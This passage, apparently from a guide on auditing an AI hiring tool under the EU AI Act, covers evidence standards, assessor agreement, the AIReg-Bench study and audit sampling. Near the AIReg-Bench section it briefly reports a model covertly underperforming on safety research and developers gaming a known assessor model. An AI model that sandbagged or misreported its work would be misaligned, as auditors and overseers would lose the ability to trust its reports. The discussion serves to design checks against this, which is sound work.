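### Materiality without money

Most audits find some faults, and the auditor has to decide which are material, meaning serious enough to change what a reasonable reader of the report would decide. Financial auditors often start from a percentage of profit or revenue. Wrongly rejected applicants do not appear in the accounts, so an auditor of a hiring tool needs other measures of seriousness. Under ISAE 3000, auditors are already expected to consider the nature of a fault as well as its size. In hiring, the relevant factors include how many people the fault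 affected and how badly, whether they could discover it and appeal, and whether it mainly affected one group. Deliberate concealment can make even a small fault material, because it casts doubt on the rest of the evidence.

Suppose the technical file gives the wrong date for a software update and also reports a test for bias against older applicants that never took place. Each is one error, but only the second is likely to change a client's decision. The auditor should therefore assess serious errors individually, even if there are few errors in total. Small errors can also be material together, such as when a dozen of them all make the tool look more accurate than it is.

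The same reasoning applies to changes in the tool. Retraining it or moving the cut-off score could alter who gets an interview, so either change would be material. Changing the colour of the override button probably would not be material, unless it made reviewers less likely to notice the button. The auditor should write down such examples before starting, for the same reason that the criteria need a date.

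### Criteria for the hiring tool

The agency, its main clients and the auditor agree on the following criteria before the quarter begins. The numbers are illustrative, and the AI Act does not prescribe them.

| Duty | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | At most 5% of factual claims are wrong, at 95% confidence, and there is no undocumented material change |
| Event logs | An outsider can reconstruct every human intervention from the logs |
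| Human oversight | Reviewers detect at least 60% of wrong recommendations, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |

For the documentation, the evidence has to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 5% in the whole file. Finding errors in 5% of the claims examined is not enough. This part of the criterion covers only what the file states, so a provider could pass it by leaving out awkward facts. The rule on material changes catches one important kind of omission. Neither part covers the reasons for the performance metrics.

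The agency fails the criterion for logs if even one gap is confirmed. The parties chose this strict rule because an average is of little use to an applicant whose own record is missing. To reconstruct an intervention, the outsider must be able to establish who acted, when, what that person saw and what they decided.

The oversight criterion uses the lower end of the interval to allow for luck in the test. If reviewers caught 65% of the errors and the interval ran from 55% to 74%, the agency would fail, because the true rate could plausibly be below 60%. Even if the agency passes, reviewers could still miss 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations. Clients who find that unacceptable would need to object before the quarter starts.

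This criterion has the same weakness as New York's pooled figures. If ten reviewers each caught 80% of errors and the other two caught none, the overall rate would be 67%, and the agency could pass if the test was large enough. Applying the minimum to each reviewer separately would prevent this but require roughly twelve times as many test cases. The parties keep the overall rate and ask the auditor to report how much the results varied between reviewers.

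## Weighing evidence on which assessors may disagree

Once the criteria are agreed, the auditor of the hiring tool has to decide whether the evidence meets them. Assessors are unlikely to disagree about a count of log entries, but much of the other evidence requires judgement, so competent assessors may read the same material and reach different conclusions. Financial auditors have rules about how much weight to give a piece of evidence, and researchers have measured how often auditors agree after weighing it.

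### Quantity and quality

ISA 500 is the international standard on evidence for audits of company accounts. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the UK edition, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a similar standard, *AS 1105*, for companies listed in the US. Neither was written for AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to them.

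Both standards require evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Its quality depends on whether it is relevant to the question and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is high, and less when the evidence is good. However, collecting more of the same weak evidence does not make it stronger. Suppose each of the agency's twelve reviewers signs a monthly statement that they read every application before deciding. By the end of the quarter, the auditor will have 36 statements, all from people with the same reason to give the same answer.

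Relevance can depend on where a test starts. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the logs leave out any human interventions. The auditor has to start from another record, such as emails to applicants, and look for the matching log entries. Picking entries from the log and confirming that those interventions took place would not reveal any that were never logged. The FRC edition gives a similar example, in which an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts should look at suppliers' statements and later payments, because the missing debts will not be in the books.

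Evidence also includes anything that contradicts the company's account. Even a refusal can count, for example if the agency's managers decline to confirm in writing that they have handed over all the logs.

### Ways of getting evidence

Auditors have a standard set of methods. The table applies five of them to the hiring tool.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: examining a record or document | Reading the dated report of a bias test | The document may be wrong or incomplete |
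| Observation: watching people work | Sitting beside a reviewer for an afternoon | It covers only that afternoon, and people may take more care when someone is watching |
| Inquiry: asking people who know | Asking reviewers when they would overturn a recommendation | They may be mistaken, or may describe what they are supposed to do |
| Confirmation: getting a written answer directly from an outside party | Asking a training company which reviewers attended its course | The outside party may know only part of the story |
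| Reperformance: independently repeating something the company did | Running the bias test again on the same data | It can confirm the result of a badly chosen test |

The standards also include recalculation, which checks arithmetic, and analytical procedures, in which the auditor looks for figures that do not fit together. For example, the auditor might notice that one reviewer decides cases in a tenth of the time the others take. That is a good reason to investigate, but the reviewer might handle easier vacancies.

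Under both standards, asking the company's staff is not enough to show that a control works. This matters for human oversight, where interviews are the easiest evidence to collect. A reviewer can sincerely describe a careful routine but abandon it when the queue is long.

### Why a company's word ranks low

ISA 500 gives some rules of thumb about reliability:

- Evidence from an independent outside source is usually better than evidence from inside the company.
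- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained second-hand.
- A written record made at the time is better than a later spoken account.
- An original document is better than a copy.
- The company's own records are better when it has effective controls over how staff make and keep them.

Each person who handles information may introduce an error or make it look better, and the company has a motive to make it look better. But people outside the company may know only part of what happened. An employer that uses the agency, for example, can confirm which candidates it received but not how reviewers treated the applicants it never saw. If the agency's own data scientist explains why the performance metrics are suitable, the auditor should not assume that her technical expertise makes her more objective than her colleagues.

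Outside evidence is also weaker when it reaches the auditor through the company. Suppose a laboratory tested the tool for bias and the agency forwards the results as a spreadsheet. A recent addition to the PCAOB standard requires auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over its handling. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from Wisconsin's accountancy institute. The auditor of the hiring tool could avoid most of this work by asking the laboratory to send the results directly.

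Two pieces of evidence that agree are more persuasive than one if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Suppose the agency's staff database shows that a reviewer completed her training. Such entries are wrong 10% of the time. The training company separately confirms that she attended, and its records are also wrong 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both records are wrong is 10% × 10% = 1%. If the second piece is instead a report that a manager printed from the staff database, the chance is still 10%, because any error in the database will also be in the report.

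When sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If the database lists a reviewer as trained but she says she never attended, the auditor should ask for the attendance list. The auditor should also ask how the entry got there, because the other eleven entries may be wrong for the same reason.

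The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements on relevance and reliability. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to have a final text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The hiring tool goes into service in January 2028, so its auditor should check which version applies.

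### How far auditors agree

These rules still leave a lot to the individual auditor, and researchers have studied the resulting differences for half a century. Among the early studies, *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974) examined how auditors judge a company's internal controls, and *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (Joyce, 1976) examined how they plan their work. In a common design, researchers give several auditors the same invented cases, vary a few details from case to case, and compare the ratings.

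One measure of agreement is the average correlation between pairs of auditors. It is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they show no such pattern. Libby, Artman and Willingham (1985) asked fourteen auditors from one large firm how much they would rely on a company's controls over the bills it owed, and found an average correlation of 0.68. Strawser (1985) gave payroll cases to 48 auditors from local and regional firms and found an average of 0.45. The gap is hard to interpret because the tasks were different, and because auditors from a single firm may agree more as a result of having had the same training.

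Two assessors' scores can be highly correlated and still lead to different verdicts. If one assessor gives four files scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the scores are perfectly correlated. But with a pass mark of 4, the first assessor passes one file and the second passes two.

An assessor's professional background may matter less than expected. Haron had 64 external and 64 internal auditors rate a set of cases, and found no significant difference in agreement between the two groups or within them. Both groups also gave consistent ratings when they saw similar cases again. Ashton (2000) reviewed research, in fields from medicine to weather forecasting, on whether people repeat their own judgements. Results varied by field, and he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". An auditor who wants to know how consistent a particular assessor is will therefore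 have to slip a few repeated items into that assessor's work.

Assessors can also agree with one another and be wrong, for example when they have all learned the same bad habit. Morton and Felix (1990), in *Assessing Control Risk*, point out that nobody generally knows the correct decision at each stage of an audit. Mistakes may come to light only long afterwards, if at all, so researchers often use agreement as a substitute for quality. Agreement does have some practical value, because an auditor in court may need other experts to testify that the work was reasonable.

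Morton and Felix also distinguish agreement in principle, where auditors share an understanding of how to do the assessment, from agreement in fact, where they reach the same result. To test whether a new US standard made auditors agree more, they had half of their participants follow a procedure based on it and the rest follow one based on the old standard. The procedure seemed to affect the ratings, but neither version clearly produced more agreement. The samples were small, so this is weak evidence about those two standards, but it is still a reason not to assume that written instructions will make assessors agree.

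### Biases

Experiments with auditors give some grounds for optimism. Auditors generally take account of how competent and objective a source is. Common biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms a first impression, are often weaker when experts do familiar work than when students do exercises. But most auditors are not yet familiar with AI documentation and oversight, so this advantage may not apply there.

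Other findings are less encouraging. In 2000 the Public Oversight Board, a US body that then monitored auditors, found that they too often relied on weak analytical procedures. Researchers have also found that auditors remember what they saw in a case differently after learning how it turned out. In an experiment on risk assessment, staff's attitudes to risk influenced audit partners more when the group had to talk until it agreed than when its members exchanged written reasons without having to agree.

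Earlier information can affect how an auditor reads later evidence. *Cognitive dissonance, selective perception and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, an experiment with auditors, accepts that they may use prior knowledge in their judgements but holds that this knowledge should not change what they perceive in the evidence. In the hiring audit, an assessor who has just heard that the agency's logs are excellent might read a vague passage in its technical file more generously, so someone who has not heard this should also read the file.

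### Legal experts and the AI Act

The research on auditors mostly concerns payroll, unpaid bills and similar matters. *AIReg-Bench* gives more direct evidence about the AI Act. It used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems across eight uses, including hiring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, logs, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

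Six people with legal training, including law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, then assessed the excerpts. Each excerpt received independent scores from three of them, on a scale from 1 (very low probability that the system complied with the article) to 5 (very high probability).

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

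Suppose two scores picked at random from the whole set differ by 2 points on average, while two experts' scores for the same excerpt differ by an average of 0.7 points. In the simplest version of the calculation, alpha is 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the experts agreed no more than if their scores had been shuffled.

The real alpha was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept the two experts' scores in the main results to avoid excluding people after seeing the data.

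Differences between harsh and lenient assessors are fairly easy to resolve, because the assessors may see the same faults and only need to agree on what each score means. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. The widest split concerned risk management for a credit-scoring system, where one expert gave a score of 1 and the other two gave 5. The average of 3.7 matches no expert's view, and the median of 5 ignores the dissenter. Someone has to read the experts' reasons to find out whether the dissenter noticed a breach that the others missed.

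The experts could also mark an excerpt as difficult, but they rarely did. An auditor therefore cannot count on assessors to identify the cases that need a second opinion.

### Whether models can do the judging

The researchers gave the same task to ten language models, nearly all of them from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the median expert, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Weighted kappa is another measure that corrects for chance, and this version counts a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap. Gemini's score was within one point of the median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. Some other models scored too generously. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert in 54.2% of cases and a lower one in only 1.7%. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less generous but did worse on the researchers'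 other measures.

The median of three opinions is easier to match than a single colleague's score because it reduces the effect of individual quirks. The difference between 0.863 and 0.651 therefore doesn't show that the model outperformed the experts. In the credit-scoring case, a model that answered 5 would have matched the median exactly, even if the dissenting expert was right.

Even so, there is a serious case for letting models make these judgments. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and those available now may read documentation better than many human assessors. They are also much cheaper. *AIReg-Bench* cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. A model could read the agency's whole file overnight without tiring. If human experts disagree this much, it is also reasonable to ask what they add.

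The main difficulty is that agreement about a text does not show that the text is true. The 120 systems in the benchmark did not exist, so no excerpt could be checked against a real system. Suppose the agency's file describes a well-designed bias test that nobody ever ran. A good model or a good lawyer would probably approve the passage. To discover the problem, the auditor has to ask for the raw results, contact the person who supposedly ran the test, or run the test independently.

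If the auditor gives an AI agent access to the agency's records, the agent could also search for the raw results and repeat the test, which would provide much stronger evidence than an opinion on the wording. But it would still depend on the agency to provide complete records, and a person might have to visit the office or interview reviewers in private. A human auditor depends on the agency in the same way, which is why the standards put so much weight on outside sources.

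*AIReg-Bench* warns that developers might also manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment. If the agency knew which model the auditor used, it could run draft after draft through that model until the score was high enough, without changing the tool.

An auditor also cannot assume that a model is always trying its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A fluent report that lists no faults is therefore poor evidence that the model looked hard for them, although OpenAI's finding does not show that models do the same when they assess compliance. Auditors need to measure what a model misses on the kind of work they give it.

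*International News* (2026), from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA), reports that in November the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI-enabled tools in audits and other assurance work.

### A procedure for double rating

For the hiring tool, the auditor can use two human assessors and a model, and keep their opinions separate until all three are recorded. This procedure suits any item that needs judgement, such as whether a passage in the technical file supports its conclusion.

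1. **Agree on anchor cases.** Before anyone sees the real evidence, the team chooses a few example passages and agrees on the right rating for each. At least one should only just pass and one should only just fail, because clear-cut examples do little to show where the line is.
2. **Rate separately.** Two assessors examine the same evidence without seeing each other's work. Each chooses "meets the criterion", "does not meet it" or "not enough evidence".
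3. **Write down the reasons.** Each assessor notes the evidence behind the rating and what would change it. They date and lock these notes before they talk, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the outcome.
4. **Discuss the differences.** The assessors work out whether they relied on different facts, read the criterion differently or gave the same fact different weight. They may change their minds, but the original ratings stay in the file.
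5. **Adjudicate.** If they still disagree, a third person reads the evidence and both sets of reasons, without knowing who wrote which, and explains the decision in writing.

Assessors can choose "not enough evidence" because a lack of support for a claim is different from evidence against it. Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory*, call this distinction critical in auditing and explain why a single probability blurs it. If an assessor says there is a 30% chance that the bias test took place, this implies a 70% chance that it did not, even if nobody has looked for the results yet.

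Morton and Felix give a similar example from financial auditing. Under the standard they examined, an auditor could give two companies the same maximum risk rating, one because its controls were weak and the other because testing its controls would take too long. The auditor should search much harder for errors at the first company, and written reasons for the ratings would show why.

A short trial shows whether the assessors are ready. Suppose two assessors each rate 20 practice passages, each passes 16 and fails 4, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who each passed 80% of passages at random would still agree 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Corrected for chance, the assessors' agreement is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If three of the four disagreements concern undated descriptions of training data, the team can add an anchor case on that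 point and run another trial with new passages.

An adjudicator should settle questions of fact with evidence rather than a vote. If the assessors disagree about whether a test took place, the auditor needs better evidence of the test, not a third opinion on the same paragraph. The agency should also have a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor reaches a final conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits of frontier AI developers, with protection against undue influence on the result. The agency could supply a missing test report but not negotiate the rating.

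The model also reads the evidence, but the assessors see its comments only after they have locked their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinions. If it raises a point that both of them missed, they go back to the evidence. The auditor should not count its agreement with them as independent confirmation of the facts, because all three have read the same document.

Before relying on the model, the auditor tests it on defects planted in a copy of the file, to keep the real evidence intact. Suppose the auditor plants 20 defects. Ten are contradictions within the file, such as two different dates for the same test, and ten are false claims that conflict with other records the model can open. The model finds all ten contradictions but only four of the false claims. Its overall score of 70% would hide this difference. The auditor could reasonably use the model to search for contradictions,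 though ten successes are too few to show that it rarely misses one. The auditor should have people check the claims against the other records.

The copy should also contain plenty of sound passages, because otherwise a model could find every defect by flagging everything, which would save no time. The auditor should vary the task description, in case the model works less carefully under some descriptions, and repeat the test whenever the model's version changes.

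Some items will remain unresolved because the evidence no longer exists or the agency will not provide it. The auditor records these as "not enough evidence" rather than as passes, even if both assessors suspect that the agency did the work properly.

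## Deciding how much to examine

Double rating might take two assessors half an hour each per item, so rating all 10,000 of the hiring tool's recommendations could take each of them 5,000 hours. The auditor therefore examines a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Financial auditors do the same with invoices and payments, under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK edition of the international standard on sampling, or its US counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*.

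### The basic terms

Suppose the agency has an internal rule that reviewers must write a reason for every decision, and that the reason must relate to the applicant. A person has to judge whether "not a strong fit" counts as a reason. To find out how often reviewers break the rule, the auditor first needs to define four things:

- **Population:** everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is the quarter's 10,000 recommendations.
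- **Sampling unit:** one of the items that make up the population, in this case a single recommendation and the reviewer's decision on it.
- **Deviation:** a sampled item that fails its criterion, such as a decision with a missing or irrelevant reason.
- **Tolerable deviation rate:** the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still call the criterion met.

The auditor of the hiring tool chooses a tolerable rate of 5%. The PCAOB standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample alone. It suggests that 10% or more may be reasonable when other evidence, such as interviews or observation, supports the same conclusion.

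Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor who tests a sample reaches a different conclusion than they would have by applying the same test to every item. Auditors worry more about a sample that looks better than the population, because clients may then rely on a process that doesn't work. If the sample looks worse, the auditor usually does extra work and discovers the mistake.

Non-sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion because of something other than sampling, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a bad reason. It remains even if the auditor examines all 10,000 recommendations.

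### How large a clean sample must be

Suppose that exactly 5% of the reasons are bad. If the auditor picks one at random, it has a 95% chance of being good. The chance that two are both good is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For a rate of p and a sample of n items:

chance of finding no deviations = (1 − p)^n

A clean sample from such a population would mislead the auditor, so the auditor makes the sample large enough for this to be unlikely. At 95% confidence, the chance must be no more than 5%. In general:

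(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 5% deviation rate at 95% confidence, the required sample size is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If the true rate is above 5%, a sample with no deviations is even less likely. An auditor who finds no deviations in 59 items can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

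| Tolerable deviation rate | Clean sample needed at 90% confidence | Clean sample needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the tolerable rate estimates the sample size, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For a rate of 1%, this gives a sample of 300.

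The formula does not include the size of the population, which has almost no effect unless the sample is a large part of the population. A sample of 59 items is therefore about as informative for a million recommendations as for 10,000. Many people find this hard to accept. Gilbertson and Herron, in *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*, gave an invented court case to 81 people summoned for jury service and 41 business students. The auditors in the case had examined 1% of the items and missed a fraud. Participants who found the auditors negligent would have wanted them to examine more than 17%, which for the hiring tool would be over 1,700 recommendations.

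Judges can also be sceptical of estimates from samples. Gilbertson and Herron describe a 1955 case in which the retailer Sears, Roebuck claimed a tax refund. A statistician sampled 33 of 826 sales days and estimated that the store had overpaid by $28,250, with a 95% confidence interval from about $24,000 to $32,500. The court rejected the estimate and made the store count all 826 days, which showed an overpayment of $26,750.22.

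The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every deviation. If an assessor notices only 80% of the bad reasons, a true rate of 5% will appear to be 4%, and the chance that a sample of 59 reveals a problem falls from 95% to 91%. A larger sample can make up for this if the auditor knows how much the assessor misses, but not if the test never detects the fault.

### When the sample contains a deviation

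Suppose one of the 59 reasons is bad. The rate in the sample is only 1.7%, but the true rate could be much higher. To find the upper limit, the auditor looks for the rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05

The first term is the chance of finding no deviations, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one, which could be any of the 59 items. Solving the equation gives an upper limit of about 7.8%, so the auditor can no longer rule out a deviation rate above 5%. With no deviations, the limit would have been just under 5%.

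In a similar example in the PCAOB standard, a sample of 60 with no deviations supports a tolerable rate of 5%, but a sample with two or more does not. The example does not cover a single deviation, which by the calculation above would support the 5% rate at only about 81% confidence.

Insisting on a clean sample is hard on companies that do fairly well. If only 1% of the agency's reasons are bad, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can allow for one deviation by choosing a larger sample at the start:

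0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 93. The same agency would then have a 24% chance of failing, but the auditor would have to examine 34 more items of work. The auditor has to choose between the two plans before looking at any results.

In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked six large accounting firms what they do after finding a deviation. Two said a team may double the sample and accept the control if it finds no more. Another said it rarely extends a sample, because it would probably find further deviations. Doubling the sample once adds little risk. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the chance of wrongly accepting the control rises from 4.8% with 59 items to 5.6% with the option of a second 59. An auditor who kept adding items until the result passed would run a higher risk.

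The agency may argue that the bad reason was a one-off, perhaps because a temporary reviewer wrote it. The FRC standard lets auditors treat a deviation as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty. The auditor would look for the same problem in the temporary reviewer's other decisions and check that other reviewers' decisions do not have it.

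If the agency has lost the record of a sampled decision and no other evidence can replace it, the auditor counts the decision as a deviation. Otherwise the agency could improve its result by losing the worst records. If the test does not apply to a sampled item, for example because the applicant withdrew before a decision, the auditor picks another item to replace it.

### The audit risk model

Auditors usually have other evidence besides the sample. Suppose a team leader at the agency rereads the reasons every week and sends the bad ones back. If she does this well, a high rate of bad reasons is less likely in the first place, and the auditor may need a smaller sample. Financial auditors use a simple model to plan for this:

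audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that too many reasons are bad and the auditor fails to notice. Inherent risk is the chance that the problem would arise without any checks. Control risk is the chance that the agency's own checks would fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it.

The auditor decides that an audit risk of 5% is acceptable and estimates an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%. The acceptable detection risk is then:

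5% ÷ (80% × 50%) = 12.5%

Replacing the 5% in the numerator of the sample-size formula with 12.5% gives ln(0.125) ÷ ln(0.95) = 40.5, so the auditor needs 41 clean items instead of 59.

The saving depends on the guess about the team leader. Suppose she stopped rereading the reasons in the second week, so that control risk was really 100%. Audit risk would be 80% × 100% × 12.5% = 10%, twice what the auditor meant to accept, and the auditor would have needed a sample of 55. The auditor could not tell this from the 41 clean items, and should therefore test the team leader's work before reducing the sample. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use for federal agencies, allows less direct testing where the auditor has found controls to be effective. It also calls for auditors to revise their risk assessments as evidence arrives.

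Multiplying the risks can make them look more exact and more independent than they are. A manager who pressures reviewers to hurry may also cancel the weekly checks, so both risks rise together. The PCAOB version divides detection risk between the sample and the auditor's other tests, and the PCAOB warns in its standard that the model is not a complete formula.

Auditors can also easily adjust the inputs to get the sample size they want. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* reports a controlled experiment in which 149 experienced auditors used an official aid for choosing sample sizes. They tended to "work backward", choosing inputs that produced a sample size they found intuitively acceptable. To avoid this, the auditor of the hiring tool should record each risk estimate, and the evidence for it, before calculating the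 sample size.

The model is also used outside financial auditing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for auditing very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. Before testing begins, auditors must assess the inherent, control and detection risks for each duty.

However, the auditor cannot use the model to weaken a criterion that the parties have already agreed. On its own, a clean sample of 41 supports a 5% limit at only about 88% confidence. The criterion for factual claims in the technical documentation requires 95% confidence, so the auditor needs the full sample for those claims.

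### Statistical and judgemental sampling in practice

A sample is statistical if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to interpret the result. Both standards also allow judgemental, or non-statistical, sampling. One common form is haphazard selection, in which the auditor follows no system but tries not to favour any kind of item.

*Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* (Hall, 2002) surveyed practitioners in all three fields and found that most sampling relied on judgement rather than statistics. Gilbertson and Herron cite a study of 64 audits at three large firms, where auditors often used statistical methods to select items but never to evaluate the results.

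By 2015 the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed were evenly split between statistical and non-statistical methods for testing controls. They typically planned on finding no deviations, but they differed in the deviation rate they would tolerate and the confidence level they required, so their samples ranged from 22 to 59 items. At 95% confidence, a sample of 22 with no deviations rules out only deviation rates above 12.7%, so a reader can conclude very little from knowing only that an auditor "tested a sample".

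People are bad at picking items at random. *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) describes a study in which 142 accounting students picked items haphazardly from inventory bins and a set of vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced their choices. Some experts had recommended doubling the sample to reduce this bias, but larger samples had much the same composition. The article also summarises three later experiments with printed or on-screen lists, in which haphazard samples again differed from random ones. The researchers had expected this because auditors try to save effort and make the sample look varied, and because some entries stand out.

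These findings are evidence against the policy at most of the six firms. Five allowed haphazard selection, and only one of those required a larger sample to compensate, which may not help. Gilbertson and Herron also report that a 1995 study of the next stage found that statistical methods produced better limits on the amount of error than auditors' own estimates did.

A computer can pick 59 of the agency's recommendations at random in seconds, because they are already numbered. This weakens the main argument for sampling by judgement, which is that statistical sampling costs more in training and design. The PCAOB standard lets auditors weigh that extra cost against the benefits. Random selection may also help if the work ends up in court. In the invented negligence case, the sampling method made no significant difference to the verdicts, but participants awarded higher damages when the auditors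 had sampled by judgement.

### When a random sample is the wrong tool

A random sample works well for estimating how common a fault is, but it is much less useful for finding a rare fault or describing a small group. Auditors have other ways to choose what to examine.

| Method | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The failure rate in the whole population is probably below a stated limit | Whether a particular item or small group is sound |
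| Stratified sample, with separate random samples from different groups | A limit for each group, and one for the whole population after weighting | Differences within each group |
| Every high-risk item | How many faults the test found in that group, with no sampling risk | The failure rate among other items |
| Targeted selection of suspicious items | Whether those items contain faults, and often what caused them | How common the faults are elsewhere |
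| Unannounced check | How staff worked when they had no warning | How they worked on other days |

Suppose the tool confused two applicants with the same name once in the quarter and rejected the wrong one. A random sample of 59 recommendations would have a 0.6% chance of including that mistake. The formula gives a sample size of about 30,000 for ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is three times the number of recommendations that exist. That figure is too high because the population is so small, but the auditor would still have to examine 9,500 recommendations for a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

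Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. For example, a program could list all applicants who shared a name, and the auditor could check each case by hand.

An auditor who examined the whole quarter and found no failures would still know little about rare failures in the future. If the auditor treats the 10,000 recommendations as a sample of the tool's continuing use, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At 40,000 recommendations a year, that could mean up to twelve wrongly rejected applicants annually. This limit would be far too high for a failure that could kill people, so the auditor would also need to study how the system could fail and try to make it fail. This matters even more if someone might attack the system, because attackers look for inputs that cause failures instead of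 choosing inputs at random.

A language model reduces the work of examining everything. Suppose a model reads all 10,000 reasons and flags 300 as bad, and people check those 300. This removes sampling risk, but the model may have missed some bad reasons. To check for these, the auditor can draw a random sample of 299 from the 9,700 reasons the model passed. If people find no bad reasons in the sample, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed reasons are bad, which could still be as many as 96.

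### Groups that differ

As with New York's pooled impact ratios, an acceptable overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 recommendations concern applicants who asked for an adjustment because of a disability, and reviewers give bad reasons in half of these cases and in no others. The overall rate of bad reasons is only 2%, and a random sample of 59 recommendations has a 9% chance of including none of these applicants.

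The auditor can instead stratify the population and take 60 recommendations from each group. If 30 of the first 60 have bad reasons and none of the second 60 do, the estimate for the whole population is:

(4% × 50%) + (96% × 0%) = 2%

Combining the two samples without weighting them would give 30 out of 120, or 25%. This gives the small group too much influence, because it makes up half the sample but only 4% of the population. Confidence limits are harder to calculate for a weighted result, and GAO advises auditors who use complex statistics to consult a sampling specialist.

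Stratifying can reduce the total sample when the items in each group are similar. It increases the total if clients want a firm conclusion about every group, since each group then needs its own sample. The auditor also has to decide which groups matter, and results may vary between reviewers as well as between applicants.

### Missing records and changes during the quarter

A sample supports conclusions only about the records from which the auditor drew it. Suppose the agency supplies 9,400 recommendations and leaves out 600 that it calls test data. A clean sample of 59 would support the conclusion that fewer than 5% of the 9,400 have bad reasons. But if the other 600 were all real recommendations with bad reasons, the overall rate could be as high as 10.7%.

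The FRC standard requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete. This is especially important when the company assembles the evidence itself, as in Lam and colleagues' method, which is based on checking a company's own assessments. The auditor can compare the number of recommendations with the number of applications that the agency's clients recorded, and can wait to choose the sample until the agency has handed over a fixed copy of the records. For audits of large platforms, the European Commission regulation forbids the company from interfering in the choice of sample and requires auditors to justify the sample size and method in their report.

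If the system changes during the period under review, the population contains the work of two systems. Suppose that after 8,000 of the quarter's 10,000 recommendations, a new version of the tool starts suggesting reasons that reviewers can accept with one click, and the rate of bad reasons rises from 1% to 16%. The rate for the whole quarter is (80% × 1%) + (20% × 16%) = 4%, which is within the limit, but the version now in use fails badly. The auditor should therefore sample each version separately and report both results.

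Even those results can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. They also want reviews after major changes and automated monitoring between reviews. The hiring agency could, for instance, agree to notify the auditor before each new release.

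### Suspicious items and surprise visits

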